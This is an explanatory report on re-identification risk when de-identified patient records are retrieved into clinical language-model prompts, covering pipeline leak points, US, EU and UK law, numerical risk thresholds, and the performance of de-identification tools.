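# Re-identification risk when de-identified patient records are used as context for clinical language models

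## How de-identified records reach a model's prompt, and who could see them

De-identification removes or replaces details that tie a patient record to a particular person, such as a name, record number or street address. Hospitals have long used it so that researchers can study patient data without learning whose data they are. More recently, hospitals and software companies have also begun keeping de-identified records in a searchable store for use with large language models. When a clinician asks a question, software finds the records that match it most closely and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model then writes an answer. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

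Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model use cases that were never in its training data. It can also show passages from individual records to clinicians, technicians and staff at outside companies who would never have opened a research dataset. Any of them could re-identify a patient by working out whom a record describes. A de-identified record has had specified details removed, but the risk of re-identification may not be zero.

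Most medical RAG systems search sources less sensitive than patient records. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (Guan, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 healthcare applications, most of which draw on guidelines, textbooks or other reference works. The closest published example of a system that searches past patients' records is the prototype in *MED-COPILOT* (Chen, Patil and colleagues, 2026), which holds 36,000 cases. Half are intensive-care stays sampled from MIMIC-IV, a large de-identified hospital database, and half are synthetic patients from a simulator. For each new case, the prototype finds similar patients, adds passages from clinical guidelines and passes everything to a model.

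Patient records are included in prompts because they may improve the answers, and Chen and colleagues tested this with the model GPT-4.1-mini. Adding only the records of similar patients raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and from 86.8% to 91.4% on the clinical part of MMLU, another exam benchmark. Adding only guidelines raised it more, to 87.0% and 95.2%, and adding both raised it the most, to 91.2% and 97.1%. However, exam questions are a weak proxy for work on a hospital ward, and no reference dataset exists for judging whether the system retrieved the right patients.

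Physicians already routinely search for similar patients with tools such as Look-Alikes, from the records company Epic, which puts them in touch with other physicians who may have treated someone with similar symptoms. The tool draws on de-identified information from more than 257 million patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Allegheny Health Network turns to Epic's "Look-Alikes" tool*. The de-identified version of this dataset suppresses geographic information, according to the guide *Epic Cosmos*. Look-Alikes leads to a conversation between two clinicians, whereas a RAG system places the matching record itself in a prompt.

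Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that searches the de-identified records of 200,000 patients for cases similar to a clinician's current patient. One record belongs to a 47-year-old woman with a rare condition who has been admitted twice. The hospital has removed her name, record number and address but kept her age, sex, diagnosis, course of treatment and the interval between her two stays, because a clinician needs these details to find a comparable case. The hospital and patient are fictional, but the assistant's design is close to MED-COPILOT's.

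### What de-identification takes out and what it leaves

The woman's name and record number are direct identifiers, details that name or locate a person by themselves. Once they are removed, her record contains mostly quasi-identifiers. Neither her age nor her sex identifies her alone, but 47, female, this diagnosis and two admissions may together fit very few people. A hospital can count how many people share that combination.

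A quasi-identifier poses a re-identification risk only when someone can match it against auxiliary information, meaning whatever that person already holds or can look up. This matching is called linkage. NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example in its 2023 guidance on de-identifying government datasets. A hospital deletes the names and medical numbers from a table that also lists examination rooms, times and test results. Anyone who has another table showing who was in which room at what time can join the two and restore the names. Because nobody can be sure that no such table exists, NIST recommends avoiding the word "anonymization", which suggests that the process cannot be reversed.

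Auxiliary information can come from personal knowledge as well as databases. NIST points out that family members, friends and colleagues may know a great deal about a person in the data. A colleague of the 47-year-old woman might know her age, the name of her illness and that she was away from work twice. This is an ordinary amount for a colleague to know, and it covers most of what the hospital left in the record.

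De-identifying clinical records is harder than deleting columns from a table, for two reasons. Much of the information is in free text, where any sentence can contain a direct identifier or a revealing detail, and NIST warns that finding these always requires domain knowledge. Records may also contain related dates and durations, such as an admission date, a discharge date and a length of stay. If the hospital treats these fields differently, someone may be able to use what it left in one field to work out what it removed from another.

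The assistant also needs a way to link the woman's two admissions. The usual solution is to replace her record number in both with a pseudonym, an arbitrary code. NIST cautions that such codes frequently increase the risk of re-identification, even when the key that maps codes to people is well guarded. Here, the code adds risk because two linked admissions give an outsider more to match than either would alone.

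### From the patient's notes to the model's answer

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) breaks a RAG system into eight steps. The woman's record changes form several times as it moves through them, and different parties hold each form.

The hospital prepares the store before anyone asks a question. Software splits her notes into passages, often a few paragraphs long. Some systems also rewrite the notes at this stage. MED-COPILOT, for instance, converts every admission into a standard layout of symptoms, findings, assessment and plan. The layout evens out differences in writing style and is designed to preserve the order of events. Each passage is still readable text and may contain only one or two of her quasi-identifiers, but the patient code links her passages to one another.

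An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. A person cannot read an embedding, but whether someone can turn it back into text has to be tested.

The index stores the numbers. The index, or a database beside it, also stores the text of each passage, because the system needs to put that text in the prompt later. It usually stores metadata as well, such as the patient code, the type of note, the department and a date. Guan and colleagues describe healthcare systems that combine embeddings, conventional tables and raw text in one storage layer. If a hospital removes identifying details from the notes but attaches an exact admission date to every passage, it undoes part of the de-identification.

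A clinician then types a question. In a similar-patient search, the question is itself the record of the patient the clinician is treating, and it may well include a name. The system computes an embedding for the question, compares it with the embeddings in the index and selects the closest passages. MED-COPILOT also scores matching keywords, such as diagnoses and key interventions, and combines the two scores. If the clinician's patient has the same rare condition as the 47-year-old woman, the best matches come from the records of the few people who share it, and those people are the easiest to identify from their details.

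The software pastes the selected passages and the question into a single prompt and sends it to the model. Arzanipour and colleagues write the answer as y = G(q, D_q), where q is the question, D_q is the set of retrieved passages and G is the model that generates the text. Records outside D_q do not contribute to the answer, so each prompt exposes only a few of the 200,000 patients to the model, though the total grows over months of questions. The prompt contains the passages as plain text, which leaves the hospital if the model runs on another company's servers.

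The answer may paraphrase the woman's case, quote from it or leave it out. Even an answer that names no one can repeat distinctive details from her notes, which is called contextual leakage. Some interfaces show the source itself. MED-COPILOT displays similar cases in a panel and highlights the clinical concepts closest to the query. Showing the cases is good practice because it helps users check the model's reasoning, but it also means they read the records directly.

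What happens to the prompt after the model answers gets less attention. The system may keep the prompt and answer in a log, in a conversation history that the model can use later, or in a cache that avoids computing the same answer twice. Each is another copy of whatever the prompt contained, including details of the patient the clinician was asking about, so deleting the 47-year-old woman's record from the index does not delete it from the logs.

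When a model is trained on records instead, its parameters may retain traces of a patient, a risk known as memorisation. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) introduces tests to detect it. Records used as context stay outside the model, so the hospital can delete or restrict them, but each record the search selects enters the prompt in readable form.

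### Where leaks can start

The fullest map of the weak points comes from Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of privacy in RAG. They searched the academic literature in July 2025, retained 145 papers after screening and analysed 72. They sort leaks by the place where they begin:

- The source documents. Staff leave files on shared drives or in email attachments, too many employees can open them, or someone writes personal details into a document without realising that the system will index it.
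- The vector database, which holds the embeddings. Weak authentication or wrong permissions can expose both the embeddings and the passages.
- The retrieved passages. A search can pull in confidential text that the question did not call for, and a technician with control over the ranking could steer it to do so.
- The answer, either when the user first reads it or later, when a stored copy resurfaces.
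- The prompt. Users type private information into their questions, and the system may retain it where other people can reach it.

Bodea and colleagues separate these leaks, which are defined by what information gets out and where, from attacks such as extraction and membership inference, which are methods of getting it out. The distinction is useful because many of the listed leaks can happen without an attacker, through a misconfigured permission or an overly detailed answer.

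The review also shows that anyone protecting a hospital index has little evidence to go on. Of the 72 papers, 56% mainly present attacks and 36% mainly present protections. Bodea and colleagues found none that deals with protecting the original text stored alongside the embeddings, where the woman's notes are easiest to read. They also scored each protection from 0 to 1 for how much attention it gets and for maturity, which combines available code, tests on more than one dataset and discussion of running costs. Stripping identifiers from the source documents, the measure hospitals rely on most, scored 0.77 for attention and 0.23 for maturity. Researchers thus often recommend it but seldom test it thoroughly in RAG systems.

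Their inventory of test data also lacks any collection of hospital notes. Its medical datasets consist of textbooks, exam questions, research literature and patients' online exchanges with doctors. Results from such material may not carry over to the long, repetitive and detailed records that a hospital would index.

The review covers only simple pipelines, and its search ended in mid-2025. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, 2026) also covers systems that split the work between local devices and the cloud, and lists indices, query logs and prompt assembly among the places where sensitive information may leak. In *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026) catalogued threats from 43 publications and found them concentrated at ingestion, the stage at which documents enter the store. This suggests that checking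 only the model's answers would miss many threats. It does not show that most patient data leaks at ingestion, because the catalogue includes sabotage, such as planting false documents, as well as breaches of confidentiality.

### Three ways a patient can be harmed

"Privacy breach" covers several outcomes, and a system can prevent one while allowing another.

The most familiar kind is identity disclosure, in which someone works out whose record it is. The colleague reads about a 47-year-old with the rare condition and two admissions, realises who it is, and can then learn everything else in that person's record.

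Attribute disclosure means learning a new fact about a known person, and it does not require finding her record. If three women in the index match everything a colleague knows about a patient, and all three developed the same complication, the colleague learns that the patient had it without knowing which record is hers.

The remaining harm is learning that someone is in the index. NIST calls the chance of this the inclusion probability. In an index of 200,000 general patients, presence shows only that the person has been treated at this hospital, but in an index built for an HIV clinic or an addiction service, it reveals the diagnosis. Arzanipour and colleagues describe an attacker who asks a medical assistant diagnostic questions and infers from the replies whether they draw on a particular patient's record.

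None of these harms requires certainty. In NIST's example, a data release raises an outsider's estimate of the probability that a given person is in a dataset from 50% to 90%. NIST counts this as a disclosure even though the outsider could still be wrong.

Some unwelcome inferences, however, are not breaches. If the assistant reports that most patients with the condition respond poorly to a certain drug, the colleague may conclude that her co-worker probably will too. That conclusion rests on ordinary medical knowledge about the wider population, and she could have drawn it even if her co-worker's record had never been in the store. NIST counts an inference as a breach only if it depends on the person's own data. For a RAG system, this suggests comparing the assistant's answers with and without the co-worker's record in the index.

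### Who might misuse the system

Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by their access and by their prior knowledge of the documents or the model's training data. An outsider can only ask questions and read answers, while an insider can inspect the embeddings and other internal parts. Combining access and knowledge gives four types, from an outsider who knows nothing to an insider who knows a lot. For a hospital, it is more practical to start with the people and companies that have access to the data.

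| Who | Access held | Auxiliary information needed |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user, such as a clinician with a login | Can ask questions and read answers, and in some designs the retrieved cases too; cannot open the index | Enough about one person to ask a pointed question and recognise her in the reply, such as her age, her condition and roughly when she was in hospital |
| An insider, such as a database administrator | Passages, embeddings, metadata and logs; possibly the key that maps patient codes to people | None with the key; without it, a few facts about the person or an internal list such as an admissions schedule |
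| A remote model provider | Every question and retrieved passage that the hospital sends, for as long as the provider keeps them | Often none for a patient named in the question; for a retrieved patient, a source that connects names to medical details, such as news reports or social-media posts |
| Someone who copies the index | Every stored passage and its metadata, with unlimited time to study them; if the copy holds only embeddings, the text must first be reconstructed | Personal knowledge of one patient, or a list of named people to compare with all 200,000 records |

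People in the same row can differ a good deal in what they know. A clinician who has never met the 47-year-old woman and a clinician who is her cousin have the same access, but only the cousin could recognise her. Hospital staff tend to live near the hospital and know some of its patients, so an assessment that treats every user as a stranger will underestimate the risk.

Misuse by an ordinary user does not have to be malicious either. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that a US healthcare organisation blocked a clinical decision-support tool after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. The data went from the user to the tool, which Bodea and colleagues list as a prompt leak.

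A provider's access depends on how the hospital builds the system. A provider that only runs the language model receives the few passages attached to each question. If the hospital also pays an outside company to compute its embeddings, that company receives every passage in the index before a clinician has asked anything. The same kind of search can use models hosted locally or reached through an outside company's interface. Rubio Jan, Wu and Ive (2026) used both in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Precision Querying and Retrieval-Augmented Knowledge Extraction*, which applied RAG to notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the MIMIC data.

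Hospitals are adopting both externally hosted and local models. *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes connections that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, which let clinicians consult patient records from inside ChatGPT for Healthcare. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that runs entirely on the hospital's own network. It was adopted by 1,028 users, who produced 14,910 conversations in five months. Both tools look up the charts of a clinician's current patients rather than searching de-identified records for similar patients, but they raise the same question of who receives the prompt. A local model keeps the prompt from an outside provider, but insiders could still see it and may now have thousands of stored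 conversations to look through.

Published studies often do not make clear where the model ran, so readers cannot tell whether patient data left the institution. In *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed 464 studies that used patient data with language models. In 40.5% of them, the researchers did not report where the model ran, and in another 12.3% the reviewers could not determine it. In 38.4%, the researchers did not report effective measures to protect the data. The review excluded studies of publicly available datasets because the reviewers assumed those had already been adequately de-identified.

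## What the law requires and how small a risk is acceptable

Whether a patient record counts as adequately de-identified depends on where the hospital is. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA sets two standards for de-identification, and a record that meets either one falls outside the law's privacy rule. In the EU and the UK, the same record may still be personal data. None of these laws sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so hospitals borrow thresholds from other kinds of data release.

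### The two routes in US law

The wording of both routes is in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the US government's online edition of the regulation. The simpler route, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier that belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names
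- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
- dates, except the year, and exact ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers and full-face photographs
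- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital can keep most of what makes the 47-year-old woman's record useful, including her age, sex, diagnosis and treatment, because these are not on the list. It must cut her admission dates down to the year, but it can probably keep the interval between her two stays, which the list does not mention. A hospital may also assign a code that lets it re-identify a record later, if the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital uses it for nothing else. Read literally, the second condition rules out using the code to link her two stays in a search index.

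Safe Harbor works well against someone who has only basic demographics. HHS, the US health department, cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents. With a full birth date and a five-digit ZIP code instead, the figure is over 50%. Neither estimate includes a diagnosis, and the woman's diagnosis is what makes her record unusual.

The 18 categories also apply to free text, but only where an identifier is recognisable as one. HHS gives the example of an intake note with the stand-alone entry "Newark, NJ". The hospital may leave it in because it could be the patient's address or the place where she had a car accident. The hospital may also keep doctors' names, even though a specialist's name can hint at the condition and the clinic.

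Removing the listed identifiers is not quite enough. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. HHS interprets this as clear and direct knowledge and gives four examples of hospitals that would fail:

- The record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.
- The patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, and the hospital knows that the media covered it.
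- Someone has told the hospital that the recipient has a table or algorithm that can identify the patients.
- The recipient is an employee with a relative in the data, and the hospital knows that the employee would recognise the relative's series of operations.

The employee example is the closest to the situation of a hospital assistant. A hospital with thousands of staff can be fairly sure that some of them have relatives among its 200,000 patients. However, the hospital in the example knows about a specific employee, and HHS does not explain whether a general expectation would count as actual knowledge. It does say that knowing about published re-identification studies does not count by itself.

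Under the other route, Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical experience must determine that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient, from the record alone or combined with other reasonably available information, is "very small". The expert must also document the analysis. HHS requires no particular degree or method and sets no number for "very small".

An expert's approval applies to particular data in a particular setting, and HHS warns that a risk level that suits one environment may not suit another. If an expert approved a research database for a few analysts, the hospital cannot assume that the approval still holds when the same records feed an assistant for all its clinicians. HHS treats some clinical details as lower risk because few people could match them to other information. For instance, the number of minutes between two drug doses may be unique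 to one patient, but hardly anyone outside the hospital could look it up. Some of the assistant's users could, because they work inside the hospital.

### Records disclosed in pieces

Both routes were designed for a hospital that prepares a dataset and hands it over, whereas a RAG system discloses a few passages at a time. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest legal analysis. It considers clinicians who describe a patient to a chatbot over several turns. Each turn can omit all 18 identifiers while the details in the whole conversation match very few people. In the paper's simulation, most synthetic patients ended up with fewer than five matches.

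Weatherhead and colleagues offer two readings of how Safe Harbor applies to a conversation with several turns. On a strict reading, every turn that omits the 18 identifiers complies. On the other, the actual-knowledge clause applies to the whole conversation, and a hospital that knows the combined details could identify a patient may not comply. They knew of no enforcement action or HHS guidance that settles the question. They also found no published method for applying Expert Determination to each prompt.

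A RAG index is easier to assess than a live conversation in one respect, because the hospital decides in advance what goes into it. An expert could assume that any user will eventually see everything the index holds about the woman, and judge the risk from that total. HHS's guidance supports this approach. The agency tells experts who approve two versions of a dataset for the same recipient to check that the recipient cannot combine them to identify someone. But the expert cannot know in advance what clinicians will type or what other documents the software will add to the same prompt.

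Under Safe Harbor, HHS generally expects hospitals to remove codes derived from identifiable health information. The guidance does not address embeddings, but they are also derived from the notes, so it is safer for the hospital to de-identify the notes first and compute the embeddings from the cleaned text.

### Whether the "minimum necessary" rule applies

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule also requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit protected health information to what a task needs. The rule sometimes comes up in technical papers on de-identified prompts. Weatherhead and colleagues, for example, say that Safe Harbor does not address it, and they call for guidance on how it applies to conversational AI.

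The HIPAA privacy rule does not cover properly de-identified records. Protected health information is identifiable by definition, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) exempts de-identified information from the rule's requirements. HIPAA therefore does not require the hospital to send fewer passages to the model, though doing so may still be wise. However, disclosing the key that maps codes to patients counts as disclosing protected health information, and a record that someone re-identifies is covered by the rule again.

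Unlike the de-identified passages sent with it, the clinician's question often describes an identifiable patient. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* lists an exception for disclosures to, or requests by, a health care provider for treatment. This would cover one doctor asking another for a chart. A company that only runs a language model is not a health care provider in the ordinary sense, so the exception probably does not cover what the hospital sends to it. If it does not, the hospital would have to limit the identifiable details in the question, though it has no such duty for the de-identified passages.

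A hospital that wants to keep exact dates can also use a limited data set, which omits names, street addresses and most of the other listed identifiers but can include dates, towns and full ZIP codes. The data set remains protected health information, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify anyone. The regulation allows its use only for research, public health and health care operations, not treatment, so it is a poor fit for an assistant that helps clinicians treat patients.

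### Personal data in the EU and the UK

The test in EU law is whether a person is identifiable, and there is no equivalent of the 18 categories. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), who oversees the EU's own institutions, set out the test in a court pleading. It takes account of all the means that the controller (the organisation that decides how and why to use the data) or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. Mondaq's *The art of staying anonymous* lists cost, time and available technology among the relevant factors, and explains that data can fall outside the definition of personal data only if the risk of identification is non-existent or insignificant.

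The EU test resembles HIPAA's Expert Determination, except that it covers the controller as well as the anticipated recipient. A hospital usually still has the original charts and can use them to look up the 47-year-old woman, so her de-identified record will normally remain personal data for the hospital.

The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that whether coded data is personal data for an outside company depends on the circumstances. In the case, EDPS v SRB, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had collected comments from a failed bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Stalla-Bourdillon reports in *Between nuance and caution* that Deloitte could not see the registration data linking the codes to people, and that the SRB had already filtered and generalised the comments. The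 European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data does not count as personal data "in all cases and for every person", because replacing names with codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. However, the duty to inform people depends on whether the controller could identify them when it collected the data, so it did not matter whether the recipient, Deloitte, could do so. The Court overturned a lower court's ruling in favour of the controller, the Single Resolution Board, and sent the case back.

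If courts apply the same reasoning to hospitals, a remote model provider might be able to argue that the passages it receives are not personal data for it. The hospital would still have to tell patients about the provider. The provider's argument could be hard to win, because a patient's notes contain far more personal detail than a generalised comment about a bank. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) also points out that recipients must make their own assessment and that the legal threshold remains high.

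The EU may yet change its definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under one amendment, data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states rejected that change in October 2026. Their negotiating position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. Final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, and *Ranking* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments there. In mid-November the *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes to data protection law as planned. For now, hospitals should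 work with the existing definition and the 2025 judgment.

UK law uses a similar test. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* that de-identification legally means the same as pseudonymisation, and that de-identified data remains personal data. Only anonymised data falls outside the law. Ford and colleagues consider the risk from de-identified clinical text very low, but only when it stays in a secure data environment, where approved researchers can analyse records without taking them away.

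The UK regulator, in anonymisation guidance finalised in 2025, suggests imagining a "motivated intruder", a competent and determined person who has no special knowledge but can search public sources. The woman's colleague is a more dangerous attacker because she already knows about the illness and the absences from work. A hospital should therefore test for attackers who know the patient as well as for strangers.

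### Numerical thresholds

In the absence of a legal number, organisations often set a minimum for the match count, k, which is the number of people in a stated population who fit all the details disclosed. If 11 people fit and nothing else distinguishes them, someone who picks one at random has a one in 11 chance of being right. Weatherhead and colleagues list several minimums in use:

| Where it applies | Smallest group allowed | Chance of picking the right person |
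|---|---|---|
| Common convention in privacy research | 5 | 20% |
| Query results from TriNetX, a health data network | 10 | 10% |
| Statistics from Medicare and Medicaid data | 11 | 9.1% |
| US Cancer Statistics | 16 | 6.3% |

Clinical trial regulators express the same idea as a maximum probability of re-identification. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada have used 0.09, or about one in 11, for trial documents they make public.

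HHS endorses no universal value of k and leaves the expert to choose one that suits the recipient. Most of the minimums in the table also apply to counts. A count of "11 patients" reveals much less than 11 sets of notes, and any additional detail in the notes can reduce the number of matches. A hospital that adopts 11 as the minimum for its index must therefore decide which details a user might know and use all of them when counting matches.

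### The chance that someone tries

The match count describes what happens if someone tries to identify a patient. To estimate the overall risk, analysts multiply two probabilities:

P(re-identification) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

Suppose the hospital estimates a 5% chance that a particular technician will try to identify the woman this year, and 11 people fit what the technician could learn. The risk from that technician is 0.05 × 1/11, or about 0.5%. Contracts, training and audits make an attempt less likely, and removing details from the record makes an attempt less likely to succeed. When anyone can download the data, the cautious choice is to set the probability of an attempt to 1.

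HHS's guidance helps with the second factor. To link a record to a name, someone needs a record that stands out, a source that names people, and a way to relate the two. The risk depends partly on what the source costs. In HHS's example, voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same data could be riskier in North Carolina.

The first factor is usually a guess, and a low figure for each person can mislead because the chances add up across a large staff. If each of 500 clinicians independently had a 1% chance of trying to identify some patient in a given year, the chance that at least one would try is over 99%. The people most likely to look for the woman, such as a cousin or a former partner, also tend to know the most about her, so multiplying an average chance of an attempt by an average chance of success would understate the risk from them.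 It is better to estimate the risk separately for each type of person who could misuse the system. A clinician may also recognise a patient without trying to, for example when a retrieved case turns out to describe a neighbour.

### What a test with no successes can show

A hospital can also estimate by experiment how likely an attempt to re-identify a patient is to succeed. It picks patients at random, has testers try to identify them and counts the successes. Even if every attempt fails, the true rate may be above zero.

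If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%.

| Patients tested, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Equivalent among 200,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 5,900 |
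| 300 | 1.0% | about 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 200 |

If a test on 300 patients re-identifies no one, up to about 2,000 people in the index could still be identifiable. The true number could be far lower, but the test is too small to show it. One successful re-identification would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

The 1% in this table applies to an average across the index, whereas the 0.09 used for clinical trials can serve as a limit for each record, so the 1% is not necessarily stricter. An average of 1% could mean that 2,000 patients are certain to be identified and everyone else is safe.

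The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and tests of RAG systems can easily break that assumption. If the 300 attempts involve only 30 patients, with ten questions about each, the hospital may have little more than 30 independent results. The upper bound would then be close to 10%, or about 19,000 people.

The sample must also represent the people at risk. Suppose 1,000 of the 200,000 patients have rare conditions. A random sample of 300 would include one or two of them on average, so the test would reveal almost nothing about the group that is easiest to identify. The hospital would need to test that group separately.

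The bound applies only to the attack the testers carried out. If they searched the web but knew nothing personal about the patients, a patient's colleague might still succeed where they failed. Testers also need a reliable way to check their guesses, or they may record a correct identification as a failure.

Finally, the result can go out of date. HHS notes that some experts put a time limit on their certifications because technology and the available information change. A hospital's system also changes as new records enter the index and the hospital replaces the model, so a test from January may not describe the system in use by December.

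## Removing identifiers from notes and measuring what was missed

A hospital should remove identifiers from its notes before indexing them, because any that remain will carry over into the passages, embeddings, prompts and logs. Software detects the identifiers in each note, replaces them and shifts the dates, and staff then check a sample by hand. Good tools now catch nearly every common name. They do worse on local abbreviations and on names that were rare in their training data, and they sometimes delete a diagnosis by mistake.

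### Finding the identifiers

The oldest tools use rules, such as a pattern that matches phone numbers or a list of common surnames. Trained taggers are small language models that learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers, then label each word of a new note. A large language model can do the same from written instructions.

Two measures describe how well a tool works:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true identifiers that the tool finds.
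- Specificity is the share of all other words that the tool leaves alone.

Pattern rules alone miss many identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for finding identifiers in 100 cancer notes from a Texas children's hospital. Pattern rules found 57.4% of the identifiers, two purpose-built systems found 75.9% and 80.1%, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0%.

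A small tagger can match a large model if it has suitable training data. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called BERT on 1,000 hospital notes. It found 99% of identifiers in similar notes and processed about 2,000 words a second. Llama-70B, a much larger model which they prompted but did not train, found 97% at 10 words a second. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) trained a compact tagger on 4,470 notes from a Belgian hospital. It found 98.9% of identifying text, about the same as two physicians working separately. Both teams ran their models locally, so a hospital does not have to send identifiable notes to an outside company to clean them.

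Sensitivity matters more than specificity because a needless deletion usually loses a word, while one surviving name can identify a whole record and every other passage with the same patient code. Suppose the notes of the 47-year-old woman in the example mention her name 40 times, and the software has a 1% chance of missing each mention. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. If the software misses only 0.1% of mentions, the chance is still about 4%. These figures assume that misses are independent, but a tool that overlooks an unusual surname once will probably overlook it again. A hospital should therefore count the patients who still have an identifier somewhere in their notes, as well as the identifiers missed.

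Running several detectors and removing anything that at least one of them flags can raise sensitivity, but it also deletes more ordinary words. Requiring two or more detectors to agree deletes fewer ordinary words but misses more identifiers.

### Replacing names and shifting dates

The software then replaces each identifier with a placeholder, such as [PERSON], or with a surrogate, such as an invented name. Surrogates are most useful when the same person always gets the same one. One way to do this is to combine the real name with a secret key in a one-way function and use the result to choose a name from a list. Nobody can repeat the calculation without the key. A US hospital that relies on Safe Harbor may prefer to choose surrogates at random and record each real name and its surrogate in a protected table, because the rule against codes derived from patient information might apply to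 the keyed method.

Replacing names consistently is difficult because notes refer to the same person in different ways. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one patient appears as both "Alexander Miller" and "A Miller", and the software renames him as two people, "Michael Johnson" and "J Clarke". The opposite error gives two people the same surrogate name. Either error could mislead a model about who had which illness.

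The usual way to disguise dates is to shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which preserves the order of events and the time between them. Hellemans and colleagues recommend using a different shift for each patient or hospital stay and, where feasible, moving dates by more than a year in either direction. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) shifted dates by only 3 to 90 days in a set of Stanford notes they released for testing de-identification tools.

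An attacker may still be able to narrow down the date shift. Staff at the Belgian hospital wrote 91.4% of notes between Monday and Friday, so an attacker can try undoing each possible shift and reject those that put many of a patient's notes on a weekend. The software also makes mistakes with unusual formats. Hellemans and colleagues found that 3.4% of dates and ages in hospital notes, and 6.0% in general-practice notes, were not changed as intended. Date shifting keeps intervals the same, so it also gives little protection against the woman's colleague, who knows roughly how far apart her two absences were.

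### What a large set of detectors leaves behind

In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) measured detection, usefulness and leakage on the same documents. They ran 15 detectors: a rule engine, a German tagger, two general-purpose models that need no task-specific training, a multilingual tagger, two clinical de-identifiers and eight large language models. They used the results to make two versions of each document, one with surrogates and one with placeholders. They dropped two language models that were far slower and did not improve detection, and they recommend the union of the remaining 13 detectors.

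| Documents | Sensitivity for people's names | Specificity | Chance that a person is still named in a given document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 German discharge letters | 0.9998 | 0.8686 | 0.05% |
| 1,268 English court judgments | 0.9958 | 0.8504 | 0.83% |
| 5,994 news and other texts in English, Chinese and Arabic | 0.9352 | 0.9318 | 5.43% |
| 58,636 e-mails | 0.9906 | 0.6235 | 1.60% |

In the discharge letters, the union missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person. But across all the types of identifier that the researchers set out to replace, 9.5% of letters and 13.3% of patients still had at least one identifier left. The union also replaced about 13% of the ordinary words. The letters may have been an easier test than a hospital's own notes, because the researchers had inserted invented names into text that was already de-identified.

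They then attacked the cleaned documents. The first attack compared the frequency of each surrogate with the frequency of real names, assuming that a common surrogate probably stands for a common name. Using a public list of names, it identified no one in any of the four collections.

The second attack tried to link mentions of the same person across documents. It built a profile of the words that appear around each person and ranked all the candidates by similarity. On the original e-mails, it ranked the correct person first among 3,697 candidates 71.98% of the time. After the union removed identifiers, the figure fell to 0.93%. An attacker who trained on labelled examples reached 3.94%, which is low but 146 times the rate expected from guessing.

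The same attack found almost nothing in the cleaned discharge letters, but this is weak evidence that they were safe, because it had succeeded only 2.73% of the time before cleaning. More than half of the patients had only one letter, so there was nothing to link it to, and the wording of discharge letters varies little between patients. A hospital index with years of notes on each patient would give an attacker more to link.

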